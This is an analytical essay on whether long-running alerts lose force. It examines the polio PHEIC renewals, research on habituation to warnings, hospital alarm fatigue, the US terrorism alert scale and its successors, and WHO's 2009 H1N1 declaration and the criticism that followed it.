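By December 2019 the committee was acknowledging "concerns regarding the lengthy duration of the polio PHEIC", without saying whose they were, but it replied that the situation was "extraordinary". Wild cases had risen from 28 to 113 in a year, and seven more countries had reported vaccine-derived outbreaks since the previous meeting in September. The committee judged the risk of international spread to be at its highest since the declaration.

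It gave nearly the same reply in WHO's *Statement of the twenty-fifth polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020), adding that the risk was increasing, and again in October 2020 and February 2021. By August 2021 wild cases had almost stopped. In WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Ninth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee was "heartened by the apparent progress" and said only that the situation "remains risky". The change of adjective matters because the Regulations define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event, and many diseases pose a continuing risk of spreading across borders without being emergencies.

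The committee did not use the word "extraordinary" again in its replies of November 2021 or June 2022. In November it cited significant remaining risks and called the next three months critical. In June it cited the importations into Malawi and Mozambique, but accepted for the first time that it was important to explore "alternative IHR measures in the future".

CGTN's *WHO* (2023) reported that in August 2023 the emergency committee raised the idea of a review committee to advise the Director-General on standing recommendations for polio. The emergency committee encouraged further discussion but thought it was too early to end the PHEIC, because the risk of exporting virus was still significant and ending the emergency "may send the wrong message at a critical juncture".

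WHO does not seem to have acted on the proposal. The Director-General renewed the temporary recommendations throughout 2024 and 2025, including an extension from 9 April 2025 (WHO, 2025). In January 2026, three years after raising the alternative, the committee again found unanimously that the emergency continued and again recommended extending the temporary recommendations for three months (WHO, 2026). It is unclear whether WHO considered and rejected a review committee or let the idea drop.

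### Attention and compliance

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how much attention the polio declaration received in 2014 or at each renewal since, so the evidence is indirect. Travel-health services still report the committee's decisions, though not always accurately, so the declaration has kept at least a specialist audience. In April 2024, Precision Vaccinations told readers that the committee had recommended extending the PHEIC for three more months, when only the travel and vaccination advice needed extending.

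In October 2020, the committee wrote that the polio and COVID-19 emergencies "need equal attention" and warned donors of a growing gap in polio funding from 2021. The polio emergency was then six years old and the COVID-19 emergency nine months old. Age may have put polio at a disadvantage, but a pandemic that had closed borders and schools all over the world would have drawn more attention anyway.

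In June 2022 the committee listed complacency among the reasons why southeastern African countries might be missing cases. This is closer to declaration fatigue, since the international emergency had been in force for at least five years when the virus arrived. But the complacency may simply have come from the long absence of wild polio in those countries, and WHO had certified the whole African region free of it in August 2020. A health official in Malawi in 2021 had good local reasons to think the danger had passed, whether or not an international emergency was in force.

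There is less evidence on the travel advice than there should be. The committee has asked governments to track how many travellers cross the border unvaccinated, but its statements of December 2019 and November 2021 give no such figure for any country. In December 2019 the committee welcomed vaccination of all ages at the main crossings between Afghanistan and Pakistan, but did not give the share of travellers who received a dose. Official figures would also need checking, because during the response in southeastern Africa governments reported high vaccination coverage and independent sampling of children found far lower coverage.

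Some states failed to comply for reasons unrelated to the age of the declaration. In June 2020 the committee accepted that some states could not enforce the travel advice while their borders were closed because of COVID-19. In 2021 and 2022 several countries delayed vaccinating against type 2 outbreaks until they could get the novel vaccine, although the committee had told them to use whatever vaccine was available. These countries had paid attention to the outbreaks but preferred to wait for a better vaccine.

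Senegal is a harder case. In November 2021 the committee found that, almost 12 months after first detecting vaccine-derived virus, the country had not responded with vaccination and the virus had spread further across its borders. The international emergency had evidently not been enough to produce a vaccination campaign, so the committee urged the government to declare a national emergency "as a means of invigorating response efforts". The delay is consistent with signal decay, but also with a shortage of vaccine or money, or with a government busy with COVID-19, and one country's delay cannot separate these explanations. A fair test would compare how quickly newly infected countries began vaccinating in 2015 and in 2025, after allowing for vaccine supply and conflict.

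Refusal by families is a separate matter. In North Waziristan, in northwestern Pakistan, all ten children paralysed by wild polio in spring 2022 came from families that had refused vaccination. Some parents there had their unvaccinated children's fingers marked to show that they had been vaccinated. Elsewhere in the region, communities boycotted campaigns and demanded other public services in return for letting vaccinators in. People who bargain in this way know that polio is an emergency, and they seem to understand that its importance to the authorities gives them leverage.

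### The argument for ending it

The case for ending the emergency is that a PHEIC must be an extraordinary event, and an event in its thirteenth year is not. Proponents also argue that using the instrument for so long weakens it, and that WHO has other ways to give the same advice.

Nobody disputes that a PHEIC must be extraordinary. The committee accepted this requirement when it answered the complaint about the polio emergency's length by calling the situation extraordinary.

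Whether polio still meets that standard depends on what it is compared with. If the goal is eradication, any wild case is exceptional, and the emergency should last until the virus is gone. But the 52 cases in 2025 were about one-seventh of the 2014 total. For most of the time since 2016, the wild virus has also been confined to Afghanistan and Pakistan, which WHO treats as a single epidemiological block because the virus moves so freely between them. It was imported into Iran in 2019 and into Malawi and Mozambique later, but these exceptions were years apart.

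The committee's own descriptions of vaccine-derived virus support arguments both for and against calling it extraordinary. In June 2020 it said that international spread of type 2 strains, once very infrequent, had become "quite common". In October it said that such spread was regular and established, and in the same statement it called the overall situation extraordinary. That word was reasonable while the change was new, but it fits less well the longer the pattern lasts, even if the number of paralysed children stays high. A long-running outbreak can still qualify if it changes unexpectedly, as polio did in 2019. But the committee then needs to identify the change, and its replies since August 2021 have mostly described continuing risk.

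The claim that long use weakens an emergency declaration has the least evidence behind it. It is plausible, and a renewal that everyone expects carries little information, but nobody has collected the data needed to show that governments or donors do less about polio as a result. The committee has not answered the claim directly. It has warned that ending the emergency would send the "wrong message", which implies that governments would relax, but it has offered no data for that either. Its worry is still reasonable. After so many renewals, ending the emergency would be the most surprising decision the committee could make, and a finance minister looking for savings might read it as the end of polio.

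WHO has tools other than an emergency declaration, and it issued standing recommendations for both COVID-19 and mpox. ASIL Insights (2024), a briefing from the American Society of International Law, notes that the Regulations set no limit on how long these recommendations can last, so WHO chose the end dates itself. The committee does not deny that standing recommendations could work for polio, and has argued only that the time was wrong.

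That reply is weakened by the committee's use of it both when cases were high, because of the danger, and when they were low, because progress might be lost. The committee called the three months after November 2021 critical. In May 2023, according to WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fifth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the next six months were a critical opportunity to stop the wild virus, and in August 2023 the campaign was at a critical juncture. Keeping the emergency in place until the campaign succeeds also makes its end date as unreliable as the campaign's, which has moved repeatedly. In 2022 the aim was to eradicate wild polio and stop type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks by the end of 2023. By July 2024 WHO was aiming to certify success in 2026 for the wild virus and 2028 for type 2, and four months later the dates were 2027 and 2029.

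Events have nevertheless supported the committee's judgement of the danger. In August 2023 it declined to end the emergency. There were 12 wild cases that year and 99 the next. If WHO had ended the emergency that summer, many people would have blamed the rise on that decision. But the rise happened while the emergency was in force, so the declaration did not prevent it. Being right about the risk also does not show that a PHEIC was the right tool for managing it, since standing recommendations could have carried the same advice on vaccinating travellers through 2024.

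The two sides could narrow their disagreement if the committee stated its conditions for ending the emergency. It already sets similar conditions for individual countries, including an extra month for laboratory work. A rule for the whole emergency might require a year without wild virus outside Afghanistan and Pakistan, with separate conditions for vaccine-derived strains. Critics could then debate whether the threshold was right, and a renewal would at least show that it had not yet been met.

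## What happens when a warning never stops

Nobody seems to have measured how people responded to each renewal of the polio emergency declaration. But researchers have measured responses to computer security warnings, which they can repeat many times while recording what each person looks at and does. The evidence from hospital alarms and the former US terrorism alert scale is less controlled, but more is at stake in those settings.

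### Security warnings in a brain scanner

People can begin to habituate to a warning very early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and fell further after that. Studies at the time tested people in a single session, so researchers could not tell whether the response returned the next day.

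Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people aged 19 to 29 once a day for five days while tracking their eye movements. In each session, participants saw 260 images, 160 of them warnings, for three seconds each. Twenty warnings appeared four times each, unchanged. Another 20 appeared once in each of four versions: with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or zooming. The remaining images were ordinary software screens, including 20 new ones each day. The new screens helped the researchers separate tiredness from habituation, because a tired participant would react less to them too.

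On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen 19%, to 7.35. On the paper's estimates, a warning lost about a quarter of a fixation (one such resting point) with each repeat, or about three-quarters over a day's four showings. It regained just over a third of a fixation overnight, about half of the day's loss. The scans also showed partial recovery between days, except on the fifth.

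The researchers expected the overnight recovery to shrink as the week went on, and they say their eye-tracking data support this. The evidence is weak. The eye-tracking test statistic is 2.64, below the 3.84 normally needed for significance at the 5% level, and the scans did not show a significant decline.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not prevent it. Eye fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly within a day, and about a fifth more slowly across the week, than fixations on unchanging ones. Attention to the changing warnings did not recover any better overnight. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, by Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, also describes a five-day scanning experiment, but it may be the same one, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

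### Three weeks of app permissions

People may only glance at a familiar warning and still obey it. To test this, Vance, Jenkins and their co-authors set up an app store and asked students to install and rank three unfamiliar Android apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had been told to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these four permissions, so any mistakes in the first days were unlikely to come from forgetting the rule.

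The analysis covered 102 students, after 32 others dropped out. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and about a third of the 7,248 warnings listed a forbidden permission. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a different one of 16 versions each time.

| Design of the warning | Students | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
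|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 47 | 87% | 76% |

A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half the size of the effect, but it is consistent with the overnight recovery seen in the scanner.

The cry-wolf effect could also explain part of the decline, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge, because students who installed a risky app suffered no harm. But this was true in both groups, and the group with the changing design rejected risky apps at a rate 21 percentage points higher at the end. Habituation is the best explanation for that gap. The groups did not differ at the start, as they should have if the red and animated versions had just looked more serious. The 11-point fall in the group with the changing design is harder to interpret. These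 students may have habituated more slowly, learned that nothing bad happened, or lost interest in the task.

The students also had a reason to skim. About two-thirds of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, so clicking through was usually the right choice. People who receive many warnings that require no action may stop checking for the ones that do.

### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive care nurses face this problem on a much larger scale. The systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms there are false or clinically insignificant. A nurse on duty reacts to 150 to 400 alarms per patient, which takes up 35% of working time. Over a 12-hour shift, that would be one alarm every two to five minutes for each patient.

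Many of these alarms stop without help. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit from monitors that measure pulse and blood oxygen. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. According to the paper, this suggests that many were unwarranted, though a short alarm can be real because a baby's oxygen level can fall and then recover. Making the monitors wait 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented most of these alarms, but it would also have delayed the other 13%, which could matter to a baby who had stopped breathing.

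Nurses often fail to deal with an alarm properly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and then either dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating it, responding late and ignoring it all counted as ineffective. Intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on managing them and to 46.9% afterwards. The manual may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effect of other changes on the ward. The study tested better handling of alarms, so it does not show whether nurses would respond better to fewer of them.

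A nurse who responds poorly to an alarm may have habituated to the sound, may have learned that most alarms are false, or may be busy with another patient. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites research in which alarm fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. This suggests that distrust contributes, although a ward with more false alarms may also have more alarms in total.

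The term "alarm fatigue" covers all three cases, so a hospital cannot tell from a high score for it whether to change the sounds, adjust the limits for each patient or hire more nurses.

### The terrorism scale that stayed at yellow

The US government ran a terrorism alert scale for nine years, and for most of that time the national level did not change. Tom Ridge, the White House's homeland security director, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002. It had five levels: green for a low risk of attack, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The level started at yellow, and the government raised it eight times. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted in 2009 that the government had never lowered it to blue or green.

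| Raised | Lowered | Where the higher level applied | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Whole country | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 |
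| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 |
| 10 August 2006 | Never | Aviation | About 1,700 |

All eight alerts were orange, except that flights from Britain to the United States were at red for three days in August 2006.

The five national alerts lasted 93 days in total, so the national level was yellow about 97% of the time. It did not change after January 2004. A scale that used its five colours equally and unpredictably could convey up to 2.3 bits of information a day. With yellow on about 97% of days and orange on the rest, this one could convey at most about 0.18 bits a day.

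The aviation alert comes closest to a warning that never stopped. The US government raised it in 2006, after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners. More than four years later, the Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed the airline sector at orange. A passenger in 2010 could not tell from the colour whether the danger had changed since 2006.

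The scale had no public criteria for raising or lowering the alert level. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) points out that the directive that created the scale did not define a "high" or "severe" risk. However, a federal plan from January 2001 had listed the intelligence that would trigger each of its own alert levels. Lowering the scale to blue was also politically riskier than leaving it at yellow, because an official who lowered it just before an attack would have had to explain the decision.

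### How people responded to the colours

In March 2003, 73% of Americans could correctly name the current alert level. In polls from that period, 57% said the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routines. These figures do not fit habituation well, because people who had stopped noticing the alerts should not have been able to name the level. However, the March poll may overstate usual attention because it took place days after the invasion of Iraq and a move to orange.

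The 9% figure is also not evidence that people ignored advice, because the government often gave them nothing to do. At a 2004 hearing of the House Committee on Government Reform, *Homeland Security Advisory System*, subcommittee chairman Christopher Shays complained that officials raised the threat level and then told citizens to go about their lives as usual. He warned that Americans could become "color blind" to the signals. At the same hearing, Randall Yim of the General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency, warned against "cumulative apathy" during long periods of preparedness. Neither man offered measurements of the risk he described.

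State and local governments responded less to later alerts. Phoenix put police officers on 12-hour shifts for the first orange alert, in September 2002, but not for later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time and kept it at yellow afterwards. Shapiro and Cohen describe this evidence as anecdotal. They also report that state and local plans gradually stopped referring to the scale. New Jersey had once threatened to close its borders if the level reached red, but its security task force's 2004–05 progress report mentioned the scale only once, in passing.

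Shapiro and Cohen attribute the failure mainly to lost trust. According to press reports, the administration lowered the threat level in February 2003 partly so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without having to go to red. By August 2004, about 40% of the public thought increases in the level were wholly or partly politically motivated. In July 2005 the government raised the level for transit while saying it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack. A month later it lowered the level, citing the lack of specific threats.

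Distrust is a better explanation for the later years than for Phoenix, where the change had already happened by July 2003, before the worst of the political dispute. Cost may have mattered more at first, since longer police shifts are expensive and the federal government reimbursed only some cities, and only in part. The alerts were also vague about where and when an attack might come. Local officials could not easily tell whether an alert had been false, because a successful warning may prevent the attack and leave no visible evidence. The record does not show how much of the change came from these causes and how much from habituation.

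By 2006 the colour system received little attention even when there was a real plot. In the five days after the airliner plot became public, the five main New York newspapers printed 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six mentioned the colour system. The press still covered terrorism, but it reported on the plot and the new limits on hand luggage, which affected passengers directly.

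### The 2009 review

In 2009 a 17-member task force reviewed the scale. Its chairs were William Webster, a former director of the FBI and CIA, and Fran Townsend, who had advised President George W. Bush on homeland security. The task force found that the scale worked reasonably well for institutions such as police forces and companies, which had written plans for each level, but poorly for the public, who were at best indifferent to it. The members split evenly over whether to keep the colours.

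They agreed that the threat level rose more easily than it fell. "The escalators need to run both ways," they wrote in an executive summary republished by Security Debrief. They proposed three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state. A higher alert would end within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The government would explain afterwards what had happened to the threat.

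The proposal put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted an alert to continue. Harold Schaitberger, a member of the advisory council that received the report, asked how quickly an alert would return to guarded. He thought New York and Washington had been in a "permanent orange" since the 2001 attacks, and that this made the status less important, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Webster replied that most of the country was still at yellow and that orange applied to aviation. The council adopted the report unanimously.

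### Bulletins with expiry dates

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replaced the colour-coded threat levels in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. The new system had no permanent level, so no alert was in effect unless DHS issued one. DHS could issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat or an "imminent" alert for a specific one about to happen. Each alert had an expiry date and ended automatically unless the department extended it.

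Neither kind of alert suited a general threat that might last for years. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) reports that in December 2015 the department added a third category, the bulletin, for trends and developments that did not meet the thresholds for the other two. The bulletin brought back something like a status alert, but with an end date.

Expiry dates did not stop DHS from issuing successive bulletins with much the same message. News Radio 690 KTSM's *Homeland Security Bulletin Warns Of 'Heightened Threat Environment'* (2022) covered the bulletin of 7 June 2022, which replaced a February bulletin that expired that day and had also used the phrase "heightened threat environment". DHS issued two more bulletins in the series and let the last one expire in November 2023. The next came in June 2025, after US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and expired on 22 September.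 The expiry dates did let the public warnings end without anyone having to announce that the country was safe.

The 2026 war with Iran exposed a weakness of this arrangement, because the lack of a public alert did not mean that officials saw no danger. US and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February, and by 2 March DHS had issued no public alert or bulletin, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026). But the department had privately warned police of possible lone attackers and cyberattacks, and several cities had increased patrols.

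A lapse in funding may also explain the silence. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) reported that the system's website carried a notice saying nobody had updated it since 17 February for that reason. Reuters' *White House halts federal security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* (2026) reported that, a week into the war, the White House held back a further bulletin meant for police, saying it needed review. The old scale would have shown a colour, probably yellow, but someone who checked the website that week could not have told whether the threat was low, the staff were absent or a warning was awaiting approval.

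### An emergency since 1979

An emergency declaration can also remain useful when hardly anyone pays attention to it. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The declaration let him freeze Iranian government property in the United States. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, such an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed this one every year. For decades, their notices gave nearly the same reason, that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out their January 1981 agreements.

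Renewals of the Iran emergency make little news, but this hardly weakens it, because it works through the law. A bank that handles blocked property faces penalties whether or not its staff have heard of the declaration. WHO's non-binding travel advice for polio, by contrast, works only if governments choose to follow it. The Iran case shows that a long-running emergency can keep its legal force, but we can learn little from it about whether people will keep responding voluntarily.

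The declaration is almost useless as a warning. It had been in force for 46 years when the war began in 2026, through periods of negotiation as well as conflict, so no one could have inferred from it that war was near.

The terrorism bulletins expired, but presidents have renewed the Iran emergency at each yearly deadline. A likely reason is that ending the emergency could remove the legal basis for measures the government still uses, whereas the government loses no powers when a bulletin lapses. A president therefore has good reason to renew the emergency even if the original crisis ended long ago. The National Emergencies Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress largely ignored this duty until 2019.

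### From screens to governments

Students in the app study saw an average of 71 warnings each in three weeks, while the polio committee has met 46 times in twelve years, or about once every three months. If a one-night break restores part of the response to a warning, a three-month break should restore more. Habituation in the strict sense is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a minister ignores a quarterly renewal.

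Vance and colleagues warn against applying results from one timescale to another, because people may habituate differently to the same number of warnings in an hour than over a day. The gap between a day and a decade is much larger. Their participants were also young adults responding alone to a task set by researchers, whereas a government responds through staff, budgets and written procedures.

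The findings may apply better to people who see an alert every working day, such as an airport worker who passed the same orange sign from 2006 to 2011. The hospital evidence is relevant to them too, because they have other work to do and most alerts don't require them to do anything.

Organisations can also stop responding in a way that laboratory studies do not capture. The Phoenix police department could decide that 12-hour shifts were not worth the cost, even if its officers were as alert to the colour orange as ever. Neither a quiet weekend nor a new colour would reverse that decision. But an organisation can also keep responding after its staff have lost interest, if someone has written the response into a plan. This may be why the 2009 task force found that the terrorism scale worked better for institutions than for the public.

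Information loss, unlike habituation, does not depend on how often people see the alert. If a national alert level stays at yellow for seven years, even someone who checks it once a year learns nothing new from it.

Governments can learn only so much from the success of changing warnings, because a redesigned notice renewing an emergency might contain nothing new. In the app store, students who looked again at a warning found a different list of permissions, and sometimes a dangerous one.

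## The 2009 H1N1 declaration and the backlash

The 2009 H1N1 influenza emergency lasted only 15 months, and its critics complained that WHO had exaggerated the danger, not that the emergency had gone on too long. If this made people trust WHO's next warnings less, that would be an example of the cry-wolf effect. The case is complicated, though, because WHO was using two alert scales for the same virus and the critics attacked only one of them.

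### Two alerts for one virus

Mexico noticed unusual outbreaks of respiratory illness in February and March 2009. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found that the virus in Mexican patients was genetically identical to one from two children in California. It was a new influenza virus that had come from pigs. Two days later Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, convened an Emergency Committee and declared a PHEIC, the first under the 2005 Regulations. Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, later chaired a review that reconstructed WHO's decisions. WHO published the review in *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011).

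WHO also had a scale of pandemic phases, which it had used for planning since 1999. Phase 6, the highest, meant that a pandemic was under way.

| Date | Decision | Known at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | PHEIC begins, phase stays at 3 | Nearly 1,000 cases in Mexico, mostly unconfirmed, with 59 deaths |
| 27 April 2009 | Phase 4 | Confirmed cases in Canada, Spain and Britain as well |
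| 29 April 2009 | Phase 5 | 148 confirmed cases in nine countries |
| 11 June 2009 | Phase 6 | 26,563 confirmed cases in 73 countries |
| 10 August 2010 | PHEIC and phase 6 end | About 18,500 confirmed deaths |

Critics focused on WHO's declaration of phase 6. It triggered advance contracts between some vaccine manufacturers and governments, and so had large financial consequences.

Chan did not declare phase 6 until sustained transmission elsewhere was undeniable. John Mackenzie, who chaired the Emergency Committee, told the review that several countries had pleaded with WHO at the World Health Assembly in May to stay below phase 6 until it had good evidence of such spread.

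WHO was also slow to end the alert. In February 2010 the committee changed its advice from "intensify" surveillance to "maintain" it, and left the alert in place. By early June the most intense activity had probably passed in many parts of the world. The committee still expected more pandemic influenza and wanted countries to stay vigilant, so the highest phase stayed in force for another two months.

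### A scale that measured spread

Under WHO's 2009 guidance, phase 6 began once the virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, regardless of how ill people became. Keiji Fukuda, then WHO's acting head of health security, tried to explain this to journalists two days before the announcement. He accepted that people would expect a higher phase to mean greater concern, but said it would mean only wider spread.

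WHO had considered rating severity in the same way. In 2008 the experts it consulted pointed out that the same virus would do more harm in some countries than in others, that early figures would be unreliable, and that severity could change during a pandemic. The United States already had a five-point severity index based on measures such as the share of patients who died. WHO decided that no predetermined index could work worldwide and planned to describe severity in words instead.

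On 11 June, in the speech announcing phase 6, Chan said that the pandemic was moderate, at least for the time being, and that most patients recovered quickly, often without treatment. People who heard only the phase number would have known that WHO's highest alert was in force, but not that the pandemic was moderate. The word "moderate" was also unclear, because WHO had never defined it and used such terms both for one patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole. WHO then stopped holding regular press conferences on the pandemic, just when it most needed to explain the difference between phase and severity.

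WHO made the backlash worse by changing documents on its website without notice or explanation. One had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO edited this and other documents to match its definition of a pandemic, which depended only on spread. People who already doubted WHO could easily conclude that officials had loosened the definition in order to declare a pandemic.

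WHO's formal guidance does not support this. Under the 1999 version, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had spread between countries and its pattern of disease made serious illness and death likely "in at least one segment of the population". The 2005 version defined phase 6 as increased and sustained transmission in the general population, and mentioned severity only as one possible factor in distinguishing phases 3, 4 and 5. By an unlucky coincidence, WHO published its 2009 version on 25 April, the day it declared the PHEIC, but it had removed the severity condition for declaring a pandemic four years earlier.

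H1N1 might well have passed the 1999 test anyway, because pregnant women and young children had a higher risk of severe illness, and either group would count as a segment of the population.

The critics were therefore wrong about the formal definition but right to complain about the website. Few members of the public would have read the planning guidance. They learned what WHO meant by "pandemic" from a web page that mentioned enormous numbers of deaths, and WHO was reluctant to admit that it had helped to mislead them.

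### The charges of June 2010

Two sets of accusations came out on 4 June 2010, a week before the anniversary of the phase 6 declaration. One came from Paul Flynn, a British MP who had led an inquiry for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments across Europe. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) argued that decisions by WHO and European health authorities had distorted public health priorities. Presenting the report, he called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was", according to PharmTech's *WHO May Have Overrated H1N1 Pandemic*.

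The full Assembly endorsed his conclusions on 24 June. In its announcement, PACE (2010) cited "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO" and complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) gives the vote as 60 in favour and one against, with one abstention. Only 62 of the Assembly's more than 300 members therefore took part.

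The other accusation concerned money. In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Cohen and Carter (2010) found that key scientists who had advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the guidance, and that WHO had never disclosed this. They also quoted Gerd Gigerenzer, a German risk communication specialist, who said that WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of 2 billion likely cases and that the public had not heard how uncertain things were.

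The BMJ's editor went further in *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, writing that WHO's key decisions had been far from free of commercial influence (Godlee, 2010). The investigation gave her good grounds to demand disclosure, but a financial tie shows only that an adviser had a possible motive. Proving influence would also require evidence that the advice would have been different without the tie.

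Chan replied in a letter on 8 June, "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making" (Mara, 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). WHO also maintained that it had suitable procedures for handling conflicts of interest, according to *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

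These assurances were hard to check because WHO kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret until the pandemic ended in August. Five members and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO judged none serious enough to exclude them. Flynn welcomed the list but again called for more transparency, according to PACE's *As WHO Swine Flu advisors are revealed* (2010).

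### What the Fineberg review cleared and criticised

WHO's critics had some reason to be wary of the review, since Chan had proposed it and WHO staff supported its work. But the committee opened its main sessions to the media, interviewed both Flynn and Godlee, and had unrestricted access to WHO's internal documents.

The review reported "no evidence of malfeasance" in 2011, and no sign that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions. The timing of phase 6 supports this finding, because an official who wanted to trigger vaccine contracts would have declared it as soon as the definition allowed, and WHO waited. None of the Emergency Committee members who answered the review's questions thought the announcement had come too early.

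The committee was much more critical of other parts of WHO's conduct. It thought that WHO should have named the Emergency Committee's members from the start, and that its rules on conflicts of interest were too weak. Chan had consulted only three members of the Emergency Committee before moving to phase 5. The phase scale had more steps than distinct responses, and WHO had no consistent and understandable measure of severity to use with it. WHO also failed to acknowledge valid criticism, such as that of the altered web pages, and did not defend itself vigorously enough when critics questioned its integrity without evidence.

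Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011) reports that Chan said a draft of the review exonerated WHO of having declared "a fake pandemic in order to line the pockets of industry", which is a fair reading of the draft. She also spoke of weaknesses that came from "larger systemic difficulties". That description fits the slow delivery of donated vaccine, which depended on donors, lawyers and national regulators, but not the secret membership list or the unexplained edits, which were WHO's own choices.

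### How many people died

The count of 18,500 confirmed deaths is far too low because it leaves out everyone who died without a laboratory test. Researchers can estimate the real number by comparing deaths during the pandemic with the number normally expected. Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, did this with weekly data from 20 countries, which held about 35% of the global population, and extended the results to the rest of the world. The review *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* gives their estimate as 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009.

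Dawood and colleagues had published a higher estimate of deaths from the virus in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2012. Their estimate covered the first 12 months of the virus's circulation and included deaths from heart disease and stroke as well as respiratory deaths. For comparison, *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics* (Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 estimate of deaths from seasonal influenza.

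| Source | Deaths worldwide | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reports to WHO | About 18,500 | Confirmed deaths to August 2010 |
| Simonsen and colleagues | 123,000 to 203,000 | Respiratory deaths, April to December 2009 |
| Dawood and colleagues | 151,700 to 575,400 | Respiratory and cardiovascular deaths in the first 12 months |
| Estimate cited by Paget and colleagues | 290,000 to 650,000 | Respiratory deaths from seasonal influenza in a year |

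On Simonsen's figures, at least six people died for every confirmed death. Comparing the 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths with the modelled estimate for an ordinary influenza season therefore makes the pandemic look much milder than it was.

The modelled figures still suggest that H1N1 killed no more people than an ordinary season does, and perhaps fewer. But seasonal influenza kills mostly the elderly, whereas 87% of those who died of H1N1 in the United States were under 65. Compared with a typical season, the risk of death there was seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults. Each death therefore meant more years of life lost on average, which a death toll does not show.

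### In what sense the alarm was false

Phase 6 was a correct warning that a new influenza virus was spreading around the world. By August 2010 more than 200 countries and territories had confirmed cases. The PHEIC also fitted its criteria well in April 2009, when a new virus had crossed borders and was killing previously healthy young people.

The declaration was a false alarm only if it is read as a warning of mass death. Chan gave no such warning on 11 June, but many people had reason to take it that way. Governments had spent years preparing for H5N1 avian influenza, which killed about 60% of patients with confirmed infections, and WHO's website had said a future pandemic could cause severe disease. The word "pandemic" was therefore frightening, regardless of what the phase scale measured.

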